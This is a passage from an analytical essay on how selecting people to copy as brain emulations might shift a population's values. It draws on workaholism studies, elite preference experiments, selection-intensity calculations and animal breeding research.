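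Much of the research therefore concerns a different kind of person from the one Hanson has in mind. In 1992, the psychologists Janet Spence and Ann Robbins distinguished three kinds of devoted worker, all of them involved in their work. *Workaholics*, in their narrow sense, feel driven to work but don't enjoy it, *enthusiastic workaholics* feel driven and enjoy it, and *work enthusiasts* enjoy it without feeling especially driven. Most current workaholism scales leave out enjoyment and measure mainly compulsion and excess. The poor outcomes found with these scales suggest that employers should avoid people who work out of guilt or anxiety, but they are little evidence about people who would rather work than do anything else.

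Some of the harms of workaholism would also disappear. Workaholics report more burnout, poor sleep and physical illness, which probably lower their performance. Ems would not get physically ill, and an employer could undo burnout by restoring an earlier save. A compulsive worker who is excellent for a month and useless after two years is a bad employee today, but could be a good source of spurs. Compulsive people might therefore do much of the short-term work, and people who enjoy their jobs might hold the long-term posts.

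Two traits on Hanson's list are also in tension, since he expects ems to be both more workaholic and more often married. Clark and colleagues found that workaholism was strongly linked to work-home conflict and marital disaffection. Two ems from the same devoted team might get on better than a workaholic and a neglected spouse do today, but present-day evidence gives no reason to expect the two traits to spread together.

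Taris and de Jonge conclude that a person's situation affects workaholism more than their personality does. Workaholism is weakly associated with personality but strongly associated with high demands and a culture of overwork. Em workplaces would probably have both, so long hours could become normal even if employers ignored workers' attitudes to work.

### Hours worked by the very able

Studies of ordinary employees include few people of the kind Hanson expects employers to copy. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth comes closer to sampling them. The psychologist Julian Stanley began it in 1971 by giving 12- and 13-year-olds a university entrance test, and researchers have followed several groups of high scorers since.

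David Lubinski, Camilla Benbow and Harrison Kell (2014), in *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females Four Decades Later*, surveyed 1,650 people from the early groups, all of whom had scored in the top 1% as children. By their early fifties, many had become professors, executives or inventors. The men worked about 51 hours a week on average and the women about 40. Around 30% of the women but fewer than 10% of the men said they would want to work less than full time in their ideal job.

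These averages are well below the twelve-hour days that Hanson forecasts. Evidently, not all exceptionally talented people want to work exceptionally hard, and employers who wanted both qualities would have to pass over most of them.

The differences within the group are more useful to Hanson. In an earlier review of the study, Lubinski and Benbow asked readers to imagine how far the output of two professors would diverge over five or ten years if one worked 45 hours a week and the other 65. At 50 weeks a year, the second professor would work 10,000 more hours over ten years, which is more than four years of work at the first one's pace. If the two were equally talented, an employer could easily tell that the second was the better one to copy.

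A later paper from the same project, *Who Shines Most Among the Brightest?* (Kira McCabe, Lubinski and Benbow, 2020), tested whether such preferences predict success. The sample was 714 people who had been graduate students in leading American science and engineering departments in 1992. Some had become leaders in their fields, such as full professors at research universities or chief executives of technical companies. Early in graduate school, these future leaders had already wanted to work longer hours than their classmates did, and 25 years later they were working longer hours. They also differed from their classmates in interests, values and personality, but these differences were small to medium.

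Because the researchers recorded these preferences first, the long hours can't be just a result of having an important job. This is the best evidence for Hanson's claim that employers would select devoted workers, and it comes from people who were already near the top in ability. But leadership posts go partly to people who want them. A scientist who preferred to go home at five might have done equally good research per hour but never applied to run the department.

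Beyond a certain point, longer hours also add less and less output. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel 2015) analysed records of British munitions workers from the First World War. Output rose in proportion to hours up to about 49 a week, then more slowly, and people who worked 70 hours produced little more than those who worked 56. Ems, who don't tire physically, could avoid much of this loss. A willingness to work long hours would then be worth more than it is now in jobs that need one continuous memory, but almost nothing in jobs that a series of one-hour spurs can do.

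Selecting for long hours could also change the mix of men and women. If the best candidates in every trade were equally able but employers chose only those who wanted to work at least 60 hours a week, the figures from Lubinski and colleagues suggest that most of those chosen would be men. Men and women in these groups also differed in how much they valued time for family and friends, so changing the mix would change the population's values. Those differences partly reflect who looks after children today, which may not matter to ems.

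### Equality and efficiency

Personality questionnaires reveal little about moral convictions, such as how much people think the fortunate owe to others. Experiments with real money reveal more. In *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite* (2015), Raymond Fisman, Pamela Jakiela, Shachar Kariv and Daniel Markovits compared about 200 Yale Law School students with about 1,000 people from a diverse panel of Americans. Each participant repeatedly divided money between themselves and an anonymous stranger, and the cost of giving changed from one decision to the next.

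An ordinary test of generosity mixes together a preference for equality and a preference for efficiency, meaning the largest total. Varying how much each point given is worth to the recipient separates them. Suppose you have 100 points to share with a stranger, who receives 2 points for each one you give. If you care about equality, you give about 33, so that you each end up with about 67. If the stranger instead receives only half a point for each one you give, you have to give about 67 to keep things equal, and you each end up with about 33. Someone who cares about efficiency gives more in the first case than in the second. A selfish person keeps nearly everything in both cases.

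Americans in general were split about evenly between equality and efficiency, but around four in five of the Yale students favoured efficiency, even though Democrats among them outnumbered Republicans by more than ten to one. The students were also more selfish on average, and more consistent from one decision to the next. Those who favoured equality were more likely to go on to work for non-profit organisations.

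If em firms recruited their lawyers from commercial practice, they would draw on the more efficiency-minded members of an already unusual group. Lawyer D's million copies might care much less about equality than the public does, even though nobody chose D for that reason.

Newer experiments with other elites found similar preferences. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025), Marcel Preuss, Germán Reyes and colleagues asked business students at an Ivy League university to split earnings between two workers. The students had no money at stake themselves, so selfishness could not affect their choices. They left the workers with much more unequal earnings than the average American would. They also redistributed less when redistribution reduced the workers' total earnings, and were less likely to hold the strict view that only differences in performance justify unequal pay.

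Neither experiment shows that more productive people are more likely to hold these views. Law and business schools may attract people who already think this way or teach their students to, and economics courses do stress efficiency. Elite surgeons or physicists might choose quite differently. But copies of an emulation would share its views even if those views came from training.

### Generosity among the rich

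Millionaires, however, gave generously in an experiment reported in *Giving Behavior of Millionaires* (Paul Smeets, Rob Bauer and Uri Gneezy, 2015). The participants were clients of a Dutch bank who had at least a million euros. Each divided €100 with someone on a low income who had no say in the matter. On average they gave away about €70, more than in any earlier experiment of this kind, whereas people in general usually give less than a third. They gave less when the other person could reject the offer and leave both with nothing, apparently because they then saw the situation as a negotiation.

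A gift of €70 costs a millionaire almost nothing, so this may show mainly that rich people don't bother to keep small sums. The millionaires also knew that they were taking part in research. James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Jan Stoop (2021) avoided the second problem in *Higher Socioeconomic Status Does Not Predict Decreased Prosocial Behavior in a Field Experiment* by studying people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They picked households at random from very expensive and very cheap homes in a Dutch city, and delivered envelopes to them that were addressed to someone else. People could see what was inside, which was either cash or a payment order that only the addressee could use.

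Rich households were substantially more likely to send the envelopes on. In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers tried to separate concern for others from the pressures of being poor. A €20 note is worth more to someone who is short of money, and people with urgent worries may never get round to posting a stranger's letter. After allowing for these pressures, the researchers found no difference between rich and poor in concern for others.

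This finding matters for ems because they would remember being rich but have low incomes. If the rich return more envelopes only because they can afford to, their copies might stop doing so when their wages barely cover their running costs. The copies would still care about others as much as before, but would act on it less.

The law students look less generous than the millionaires partly because they were dividing sums that mattered to them with strangers who might have been as well off as they were. A person can be glad to give €70 to somebody poor and still prefer a policy that increases the total but distributes it less equally. A population descended from such people might be charitable in individual cases but care little about equality.

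### The personalities of wealthy people

Personality studies of the rich find a fairly consistent pattern. Marius Leckelt and colleagues (2019), in *The Rich Are Different*, compared 130 Germans with at least €1 million each in financial assets with a representative sample of about 23,000 people. The wealthy group was more emotionally stable, extraverted, open and conscientious, and less agreeable. The researchers described them as people who focus more on themselves than on others. In 2022, some of the same researchers studied a larger German sample and found that the typical profile of the rich was clearer in people who had made their own fortunes than in those who had inherited them.

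On every trait except agreeableness, the wealthy differ from the public in the direction Hanson expects of ems. The exception fits the evidence on pay. Disagreeable people keep more of what they produce, and someone who builds a company must also refuse requests, dismiss staff and risk other people's disapproval. Hanson compares the founders of the large clans with billionaires, but most billionaires own businesses and employ others. An em employer looking for a million engineers has little use for someone whose talent is owning businesses. Large clans might therefore look more like outstanding employees than like the rich, while ems who ran firms or invested their clans' money might resemble today's wealthy quite closely.

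### What employers look for

These traits come along with productivity, but employers can also pay for good character directly. Leal (2025), in *Hiring Intrinsically Motivated Agents*, tested how much they would pay. He had 20 people act as workers and scored each from 0 to 10 on ability (how many sums they got right) and generosity (how many tokens they shared with a stranger). Another 96 participants, mostly students, acted as managers. They saw both scores and said how much money they would accept in place of whatever each worker earned them.

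In one job, workers gained nothing by shirking, and managers cared almost entirely about ability. In the other, workers could earn money for themselves by neglecting the manager's work, so a generous worker should have been a safer choice. Even in that job, managers valued one more correct answer about three times as much as one more shared token, and managers from science and engineering fields valued it about eight times as much.

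Real employers may have stronger reasons to care about character. Leal cites Michael Housman and Dylan Minor (2015), who found that a toxic employee can cost a firm more than twice what it gains from a superstar. But Leal's managers used generosity as a clue to how someone would behave when nobody was watching. An em employer could instead test copies of each candidate directly. A person whose professional pride keeps them from shirking would do as well in the test as one whose kindness does.

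Some of Leal's managers seemed to value generosity for its own sake. The most generous third gave it 76% more weight than the others did. Managers who were more generous than able gave it extra weight even in the job where shirking gained workers nothing. If people like this owned the first em firms, they might deliberately copy generous workers, though competitors could then undercut them.

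## Breeding experiments and a calculation: how far other traits would move

Employers who cared only about output would still change the population's other traits. Tall people tend to weigh more, so a coach who chooses players only by height ends up with a heavy team. Breeders use the term *correlated response* for a change in one trait that comes from selecting on another. Its size depends on how strongly the two traits are correlated and how strict the selection is. In studies of workers, personality and intelligence mostly correlate with job performance at only about .1 to .2, but employers of emulations could select far more strictly than any employer or farmer does today.

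### The formula

Walsh (2023), in *Selection on Multiple Traits*, distinguishes the change among the individuals selected from the change among their offspring. Measured in standard deviations, the change among the selected individuals is

shift = *r* × *i*

where *r* is the correlation between the two traits and *i* is the *selection intensity*, meaning how far the selected individuals exceed the average on the trait used to choose them. If the correlation is 0.2 and the chosen people average 2 standard deviations above the mean in productivity, they will average 0.4 above it on the other trait.

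The change among offspring depends on genes:

shift in offspring = *i* × *h*₁ × *h*₂ × *g*

Here *g* is the correlation between the genetic influences on the two traits. The squares of *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the traits' heritabilities, roughly the share of the differences between individuals that parents pass on. In Walsh's example, a breeder picks parents who are 10 units above average on a trait with a heritability of 0.5, so their offspring are 5 units above average. The parents also happen to be 5 units above average on a second trait, with a heritability of 0.3. On that trait the offspring could be above average, below it or exactly average, depending on how far the same genes affect both traits, so we can't predict a gain of 1.5 units just by multiplying 5 by 0.3.

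Even with good genetic data, breeders often fail to predict how selecting for one trait will change another. *Some observations on asymmetrical correlated responses to selection* cites a fruit-fly experiment on wing and thorax length whose results agreed well with predictions, but notes that in other experiments the response often differed depending on which of two traits the breeder selected for.

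Copying avoids this difficulty because copies keep learned habits as well as inherited ones. The simple formula therefore gives the whole shift. Breeding from the same people would shift their children only half as far if both traits had a heritability of 0.5 and the genetic correlation equalled the observed one.

A trait can shift without anyone wanting it to. In another of Walsh's examples, selection acted against protein, but the selected individuals still had more of it than average because protein was correlated with the other traits under selection. Ems could likewise become more agreeable even if employers found agreeableness a slight nuisance, as long as agreeable people tended to have other qualities employers wanted.

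### A thousand people out of 8.2 billion

The following estimate applies the formula to Hanson's figure of about a thousand originals, but the estimate itself is not his. It assumes that employers can measure productivity accurately, that productivity follows a bell curve, and that employers choose the thousand most productive people alive.

A thousand people out of 8.2 billion is one in 8.2 million. On a bell curve, that fraction lies more than 5.16 standard deviations above the mean. The average of the people beyond this cutoff, called the selection intensity, is the height of the curve at the cutoff (0.000000652) divided by the fraction of people beyond it (0.000000122), or about 5.3. A trait that correlates with productivity at 0.2 therefore shifts by 0.2 × 5.3, or about 1.1 standard deviations.

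The spread of the second trait shrinks much less. Its new variance, as a share of the old, is

1 − *r*² × *i* × (*i* − *c*)

where *c* is the cutoff. With the figures above, *i* × (*i* − *c*) is about 0.97. For a correlation of 0.2, the variance is therefore 1 − 0.04 × 0.97, or 96% of the original. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so it stays at 98%.

The last two columns of the table show what percentage of the originals would come from the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring tenths of humanity on the trait. If the originals were chosen at random, both figures would be 10%.

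| Correlation with productivity | Shift in the average | Remaining spread | From humanity's lowest tenth | From humanity's highest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 99.9% | 6% | 15% |
| 0.2 | 1.1 | 98% | 0.8% | 41% |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 92% | 0.01% | 82% |

If the trait is a tendency to put work before leisure and the correlation is 0.2, the average original would have a stronger tendency than about 86% of people. The originals would differ from each other almost as much as people in general do, but only about eight of the thousand would come from the tenth of humanity most inclined to put leisure first. With a correlation of 0.4, probably none would.

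Even a correlation of 0.05, which is too small for most workplace studies to detect, would reduce the lowest tenth's share of the originals from 10% to 6%. But many moral and political convictions may not correlate with productivity at all, in which case selection for output would not systematically move them.

The result depends much more on the correlation than on how many people are available. Choosing the best 1% gives a selection intensity of about 2.7, and choosing one person in 8.2 million only doubles that. If only 100,000 people volunteered for scanning and employers took the best thousand, a trait correlated at 0.2 would shift by 0.5 standard deviations instead of 1.1, not counting any difference between volunteers and everyone else.

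### How reliable the estimate is

Nobody has measured these correlations among people as exceptional as the originals. Even the largest collection of data on conscientiousness at work, with 1.1 million participants, would probably not include anyone at the one-in-8.2-million level. The estimate extends a straight line from ordinary workers to far more productive ones. If the line flattened out above 3 standard deviations of productivity, the shift for a correlation of 0.2 would be 0.6 standard deviations. This could well happen with conscientiousness, since very high levels seem to bring no further gain in performance.

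Productivity may also not follow a bell curve so far from the average. If the top thousand averaged 10 standard deviations above the mean, and the straight-line relationship between productivity and the second trait still held, that trait would shift by 2 standard deviations. Measurement errors would make the shift smaller. If employers relied on a test that correlated with true productivity at 0.7, and its errors were unrelated to the second trait, the shift would fall from 1.1 to about 0.75.

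Productivity also depends on different traits in different jobs. Suppose employers choose the best person in the world for each of a thousand jobs, about 6.4 standard deviations above average at that job. If a love of novelty helps in half of the jobs and hurts in the other half, with correlations of 0.2 and −0.2, one group of originals will average 1.3 standard deviations above humanity and the other 1.3 below. The overall average will not move, but the spread will be about 1.6 times humanity's. Selection for different jobs could therefore preserve or even increase variety in traits that help in some jobs and hurt in others. It would not preserve variety in traits that hurt in almost every job, such as unreliability.

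### How unequal copying reduces a thousand originals to about 34

Some clans would be much larger than others. Hanson's *History of Inequality*, on Overcoming Bias, discusses the sizes of nations, towns and firms, which above some minimum roughly follow Zipf's law. Under this law, the second largest is half the size of the largest, the third largest is a third the size, and so on. If a thousand clans followed this pattern, the largest would contain 13% of all ems, the ten largest 39%, and the 500 smallest 9%.

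To measure how concentrated such a population is, pick two ems at random and ask how likely they are to be copies of the same person. The chance is the sum of the squares of the clans' shares:

0.134² + 0.067² + 0.045² + … ≈ 0.029

The *effective number of originals* is the number of equal-sized clans that would give the same chance, which is 1/0.029, or about 34.

Chance differences in the founders' personalities matter much more in such a population. The average on any value would typically differ from its expected level by 0.17 standard deviations, compared with about 0.03 for a thousand equal clans. Suppose the founder of the largest clan is 2 standard deviations more religious than the average person, for reasons unrelated to work. This alone would raise the average religiosity of all ems by 0.27 standard deviations, as much as strict selection would if religiosity correlated with productivity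 at 0.05.

Unequal copying can also narrow the range of values more than the choice of originals does. For a value that correlates with productivity at 0.05, choosing the thousand originals reduces the spread by about 0.1%, and unequal copying reduces it by a further 1.5% on average. Both effects are small because a few dozen people can differ almost as much as a few billion. Unequal copying has a larger effect on how common minority views are. A view held by one original in ten would usually be held by 9% to 11% of ems if the clans were equal, but by 5% to 15% under the unequal pattern. A view held by only one original would be held by 13% of ems if that person founded the largest clan, and by about one in 4,000 if the clan ranked 500th.

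The thought experiment *What If Everyone Was A Clone?* reaches a similar conclusion about founders. A population that starts from a few clones varies less because it lacks people at the extremes. But one that starts from millions can have more people at the extremes than a population that reproduces sexually, because cloning doesn't average two parents' traits.

The figure of 34 depends heavily on how quickly clan size falls with rank. If size fell with the square root of rank, so that the fourth clan was half as large as the first, the effective number would be about 510. If it fell with rank to the power of 1.5, the effective number would be about five. Hanson expects the top few clans to slowly become more dominant during the em era, partly because employers would learn which clans were best at which jobs and partly because clans' wealth would drift randomly. The effective number would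 then keep falling after employers had finished choosing originals.

The number of clans would be lower still within a single occupation. In Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Inequality*, Hanson expects a few clans to dominate each one. If three equal clans supplied all the judges, the judges' average on a given value would typically differ from its expected level by 58% of a standard deviation, so the courts could be unusually harsh even if ems as a whole were not.

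### Hens selected by the cage

Hens in crowded cages peck each other, sometimes to death, and farmers usually trim their beaks to limit the damage. In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began an experiment to breed hens that could live together with their beaks intact. He kept each cock's daughters together in one cage, then either bred from the whole family or rejected all of it (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). For comparison, he kept unselected hens in cages of their own.

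Between the second and sixth generations, annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% to 8.8%, slightly less than the 9.1% among the unselected hens living alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of this gain came from survival. Hens lived an average of 348 days of the year instead of 169, while their daily rate of laying rose by about 30%.

Commercial breeders had meanwhile selected hens from the same stock for about twenty years by how well they laid in single-bird cages. Muir, Cheng and Croney (2014), in *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*, describe a comparison of these commercial hens, the group-selected hens and unselected hens. The commercial hens laid the most eggs in single-bird cages. In cages of twelve, the group-selected hens laid the most, and death rates by 58 weeks of age differed greatly.

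| Line of hens | How breeders selected it | Deaths in 12-hen cages |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial | By each hen's output when housed alone | 89% |
| Control | No selection | 54% |
| Group-selected | By the output and survival of the whole cage | 20% |

Craig and Muir (1996) studied the behaviour of the same three stocks, using 48 sets of cages of each kind. The death rates are far higher than a farmer would see, because the birds had intact beaks and the mortality tests used full light, whereas farms trim beaks and dim the lights. The commercial breeders did not intend to produce hens that killed each other, but they chose hens by a measure that left out the effect on other hens, and that effect got worse.

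Experiments on quail gave similar results. In an experiment described in *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime*, researchers selected one line of quail only for a bird's genetic effect on its own weight, and a second line for that effect plus its effect on its cage mates. After six generations, the first line had gained no weight and more of its birds were dying. The second line had gained weight steadily, by about half a gram per hatch. Muir and colleagues later selected quail for weight in cages of sixteen. When the birds in a cage were related, weight increased about ten times as fast as when researchers grouped them at random, and fewer died (6.6% against 8.5%).

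### Why selection can backfire in groups

Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues (2014), in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, explain these results by adding up each animal's effects on the whole group. In a group of *n*, the total effect is

total = effect on itself + (*n* − 1) × effect on each companion

Suppose a hen's aggression makes her lay 20 more eggs a year but makes each of her eleven cage mates lay 3 fewer. Her total effect on the cage is 20 − 33, or −13 eggs. A farmer who compares individual hens will breed from her, and the next generation's cages will produce fewer eggs.

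Whether selecting individuals helps or harms the group depends on how closely its members are related. Ellen and colleagues show that the response has the same sign as

*r* × *V* + (1 − *r*) × (*D* + (*n* − 1) × *C*)

where *r* now stands for relatedness, *V* for the variance of the total effects, *D* for the variance of animals' effects on themselves, and *C* for the covariance between the effect on oneself and the effect on a companion. A negative *C* means that those who do well tend to harm others. With invented values of 12 for *n*, 1 for *D*, −0.15 for *C* and 2.54 for *V*, the result is −0.65 among unrelated animals, so selection backfires. Among clones it is +2.54, because an animal surrounded by clones suffers from whatever harm its own type does. The result becomes positive once relatedness passes about 0.2, less than that of half-siblings.

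An abrasive emulated lawyer will look unproductive if an employer tests her in an office staffed entirely by her own copies. If the employer instead tests her alone and then puts her in a team with members of other clans, it will repeat the commercial breeders' mistake.

### Copying whole teams

Hanson expects employers to copy whole teams, whose members would work, socialise and retire together. An employer who keeps the most productive of a thousand teams selects as Muir did, and will favour people who make their colleagues more productive. If cooperative people have this effect, teams that include them will spread even if other people produce more on their own.

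Selection by team would probably work better for emulations than for animals. According to *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, group selection is most effective when groups are small, their members are closely related, few outsiders join, and a failed group leaves no survivors to breed elsewhere. These conditions are so rare in nature that most biologists doubt that group selection explains how cooperation evolved. An employer could easily meet most of them by copying successful teams intact and ending the others. The members wouldn't need to be related, because a copied team keeps the same members and friendships. Hens in a successful cage pass on only half their genes to each chick, so a good combination breaks up unless the birds are already similar.

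Employers would also have a financial reason to do it. *The Role of Genetic Selection on Agonistic Behavior and Welfare*, a paper on pregnant sows housed in large groups, notes that commercial breeders will not select against undesirable behaviour unless doing so also improves production, and that selecting pigs for their effect on their companions' growth has reduced biting and tail damage. It also cites a study of mice in which companions' genes explained up to 29% of the variation in some health and disease traits. If colleagues affect an em's work nearly as much, an employer who ignored these effects would lose a good deal of output.

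The kindness this favours might not extend beyond the team. Muir's hens had to get on with their cage mates, but the experiment didn't reward good behaviour towards hens in other cages. Em teams would compete with each other, so selection could favour ems who are warm to colleagues and ruthless towards rivals. Selecting by team would also have little effect on spurs that work alone, since employers might choose them by solo output, as the commercial breeders chose their hens.

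### The tame foxes

The best-known evidence that selecting for one trait changes others comes from a Soviet experiment that the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began in 1959 with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from fur farms. Researchers put a gloved hand into each fox's cage and bred from the foxes that reacted with the least fear and aggression. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* reports that they bred about 5% of the males and 20% of the females in each generation, and occasionally brought in foxes from other farms to limit inbreeding. If they chose strictly by tameness, the selection intensity averaged about 1.7 per generation, a third of the intensity of selecting the top thousand people out of 8.2 billion.

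Within about ten generations, the tamest foxes sought out human company. Some also had floppy ears, white patches or curled tails, though the breeders had not selected for these traits. Many biologists took this as proof that selecting for tameness produces a *domestication syndrome*, a set of traits that tame animals of many species share.

Lord, Larson and colleagues dispute this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019). They traced the foxes to farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had kept foxes since the late nineteenth century and selected them for their coats. Photographs and records show that some of these foxes were already friendly and had white patches or floppy ears. The unselected changes in the Soviet foxes were also less common than popular accounts suggest.

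| Trait | Tame foxes | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

Lord and colleagues found no evidence that the tamer foxes in the selected population were more likely to have these traits. They also point out that with so few founders, chance alone could explain even large differences.

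Other biologists defended the experiment. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (Gleeson and Wilson, 2023) reports the archaeologist Melinda Zeder's objection that signs of the syndrome in the founders can't refute its existence. *The domestication of the larynx* cites a similar experiment on wild-caught rats, in which selecting for tameness also changed physiology and brain chemistry. *Defining the domestication syndrome* argues that the syndrome exists but covers only a small core of traits, and agrees there is little evidence that shared genes cause it. *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, a reply by Lord, Larson and Karlsson, cites a large study of dogs that failed to find the expected links between appearance and behaviour. Gleeson and Wilson suggest that domestic animals resemble each other because captivity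 changed how they all competed for mates and raised young, which requires no genetic link between the traits.

The critics don't dispute that the foxes became tame. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* describes the speed of the change as strong evidence that the founders already carried the necessary genes. This somewhat supports Caplan's view that owners could get docile ems if they wanted them, because people vary in docility too. The evidence for side effects is much weaker.

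The dispute over genes hardly matters for copying, however. If the tamest fox had a white patch, copying that fox would preserve the patch every time, while breeding would preserve it reliably only if tameness and the patch shared genes or the breeders were lucky. Lord and colleagues attribute the foxes' appearance to accidents of ancestry, and such accidents would have an even larger effect in a population with an effective number of 34 originals.

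### What breeding can do that copying can't

Breeding mixes the genes of different parents in each generation, so breeders can eventually produce animals more extreme than any of the founders. Copying reaches its limit once employers have found the best people to copy. In the calculation, the thousand originals average 1.1 standard deviations above the human average on a trait correlated at 0.2 with what employers select for. Further copying will not raise that figure unless some clans grow at the expense of others or the copies change.

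The experiments that Shulman expected clans to run on their own copies would remove this limit. Suppose a clan makes a thousand copies, alters each one differently and keeps the most productive. The winner's gain in output will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If an alteration's effect on output correlates at 0.2 with its effect on, say, affection for friends, the winner's affection will shift by about 0.65 standard deviations, again measured across the alterations. One round might make no noticeable difference, but after ten rounds, each starting from the previous winner, the expected shift would be 6.5 of these standard deviations, and the clan could end up with a mind unlike any of the people it might have scanned.

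## Moral argument: whether a population of devoted workers would have worse values

A population can differ from humanity without having worse values. If every em were honest, ems would not be representative of humanity, which includes many liars, but most people would consider that an improvement. A perfectly representative population would keep humanity's present share of cruelty and prejudice. People need a standard to call a population's values worse, which could be their own values, the ems' own judgment, or how much moral variety is left.

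### Whose judgement counts

In his Slate Star Codex review, Alexander judges the future by present values. He complains about people who approve in advance of whatever the future will believe, since they usually imagine only more progressive versions of their own views. He accepts that our ancestors would have been horrified by the present, and he finds it hard to object on utilitarian grounds to people whom selection has made happy to work eighteen hours a day. He still wants to defend his own values, which he calls "provincial and arbitrary".

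People today disagree about values, so judging em society by present values doesn't give a single answer. Many people in poor countries already value hard work, religion and authority highly, and might like em society better than Alexander does. The judgment is clearest on things nearly everyone cares about, such as looking after children.

Hanson advises readers who dislike his forecast to look at the em era first as a typical resident would, to see what ems enjoy and take pride in, and to listen to their criticisms of our time. This is good advice for readers who might be reacting only to strangeness. But ems' approval of their own era would be weak evidence that it is good, because employers would have copied people who like living this way. We would learn much only if people chosen for their love of work still hated their lives, which would mean something was very wrong.

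It would also be hard to count ems' opinions. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Strange Intelligence*, points out that ideas about individual rights assume stable, countable persons, and that beings who can divide and merge at will don't fit this assumption. If the sizes of a thousand clans followed Zipf's law, one vote per em would give the largest clan a thousand times as many votes as the smallest. The result would depend mainly on how often employers had copied each person, which is the practice the ems would be judging. One vote per clan would avoid this, but would give a clan of a thousand the same say as a clan of a billion.

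Moral variety is a standard for judging a whole population, not any one person's values. Even if every workaholic is admirable, a world of only workaholics could still lack something valuable. Variety matters most to people who are unsure which moral views are correct, because a view is unlikely to persuade anyone once nobody holds it.

### The value of a life spent working

Alexander's harshest remarks concern ems whose minds technicians have altered until they can think only about their current task. He wasn't sure what it would mean for such workers to be conscious, since "they're not doing anything interesting with the consciousness". If he meant that they might have no experiences, their concentration isn't evidence for that, because a surgeon in the middle of a difficult operation is intensely conscious. He may instead have meant that their experiences would be worth little, which depends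 on the work. A mathematician absorbed in a proof has an inner life that many people would envy. A spur that checks invoices for an hour and then ends has much less of an inner life, and such spurs could far outnumber mathematicians.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson read the remark as a judgement of work-focused people in general. He attributed it to the forager preference for leisure, and thought Alexander gave too little weight to civilisation's gains in population, comfort and lifespan. He added that most of the people we respect and celebrate tend to be workaholics. Hanson was answering a broader claim than Alexander had made, since Alexander had placed ems with leisure, ems without leisure and altered ems at different points on a spectrum. Hanson also granted that it is reasonable to worry about what would be lost.

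Calling a preference "forager" explains where it came from but doesn't show that it is mistaken. Hanson also explains farmer values by their origins, and if anything his theory favours forager values, because people return to them once they have less to fear. But this is no argument against an em who loves law, since neither fear nor pressure made her love it.

The point about admiration is harder to dismiss, because people do admire obsessive scientists, composers and surgeons. But they admire them partly for what they achieve. A researcher who works eighty hours a week on a vaccine would be admired much less for spending those hours on a negligible gain in some measure of output. People also admire sacrifice, and an em who never wanted a free evening gives up nothing by working every evening. And today's workaholics live among others who raise children, nurse the sick and keep old friends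 company, and someone can admire the workaholics without wanting everybody to live as they do.

*Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) describes Cam, a real sixty-year-old man who has cleaned up the student cafeteria at the University of California, Riverside, since he graduated from the university in the 1980s. He is content with this modest work and has never sought a more prestigious job. He likes playing a small part in university education, stops professors for short intellectual conversations, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. Schwitzgebel sees no lack of self-respect in this life, because the job serves Cam's own interests. He thinks a robot who chose such a life for similar reasons should be ready to quit if conditions became bad.

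Ems would have less of a life outside work than Cam has, and would find it harder to quit. An em who stops earning must give up its hardware or retire to a very slow speed, which is cheap but would cut it off from everyone it knew at work. Cholbi (2025) argues in *Forms of forced labor* that people can force others to work by withholding a benefit as well as by threatening harm, and the money that keeps an em running is a very large benefit. Cam's decision to stay in his job is therefore better evidence that the job is good than an em's would be.

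Hanson is right that a life devoted to work can be very good. But the people he has in mind usually had other options and lived among people who cared about other things, and most ems might have neither.

### Contentment produced by selection

In *Sour grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster raised a problem with judging by contentment. In the fable, a hungry fox cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Someone who judges only by whether people get what they want would see no loss in keeping the grapes from the fox, who no longer wants them. But the fox stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so his indifference can hardly justify keeping them from him. Elster used the term *adaptive preferences* for wants that people adjust to fit their options.

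Selection can produce the same contentment without changing anyone's mind. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that Elster was describing an unconscious change within one person, who finds an impossible wish painful and gives it up. Suppose that out of 100 foxes, 95 love grapes and five have never cared for them, and someone copies only those five. Soon almost every fox is content without grapes, and none has deceived itself. Their contentment is real, and it counts in favour of their lives. But we couldn't find out whether grapes matter by surveying these foxes, because hardly any grape-lovers would be left to answer. In the same way, we could learn little about how much leisure people need from a population of happy workaholics.

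Some ems would be more like Elster's fox. Hanson expected lenders to favour pliable borrowers, whose standard for a decent life drops whenever wages fall. These ems would be forming adaptive preferences.

*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn 2011) contrasts this process with deliberate character planning, in which someone recognises that an option is closed and sets out to value what remains. Colburn argues that adaptive preferences are bad because they have causes that the person cannot be aware of. If the fox admitted that he called the grapes sour only because he couldn't reach them, he could hardly go on believing it. An em chosen for her love of law can learn exactly why employers copied her and still love law, so this objection does not apply to her. It probably does apply to a borrower who tells himself after every pay cut that holidays were always dull.

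People may also stop accepting hardship when their circumstances change. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001) that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. Her book chapter of the same name describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti found the abuse painful but thought it was part of women's lot in life. She eventually left, came to hold firm views about her bodily integrity, and now helps other battered women report abuse to the police.

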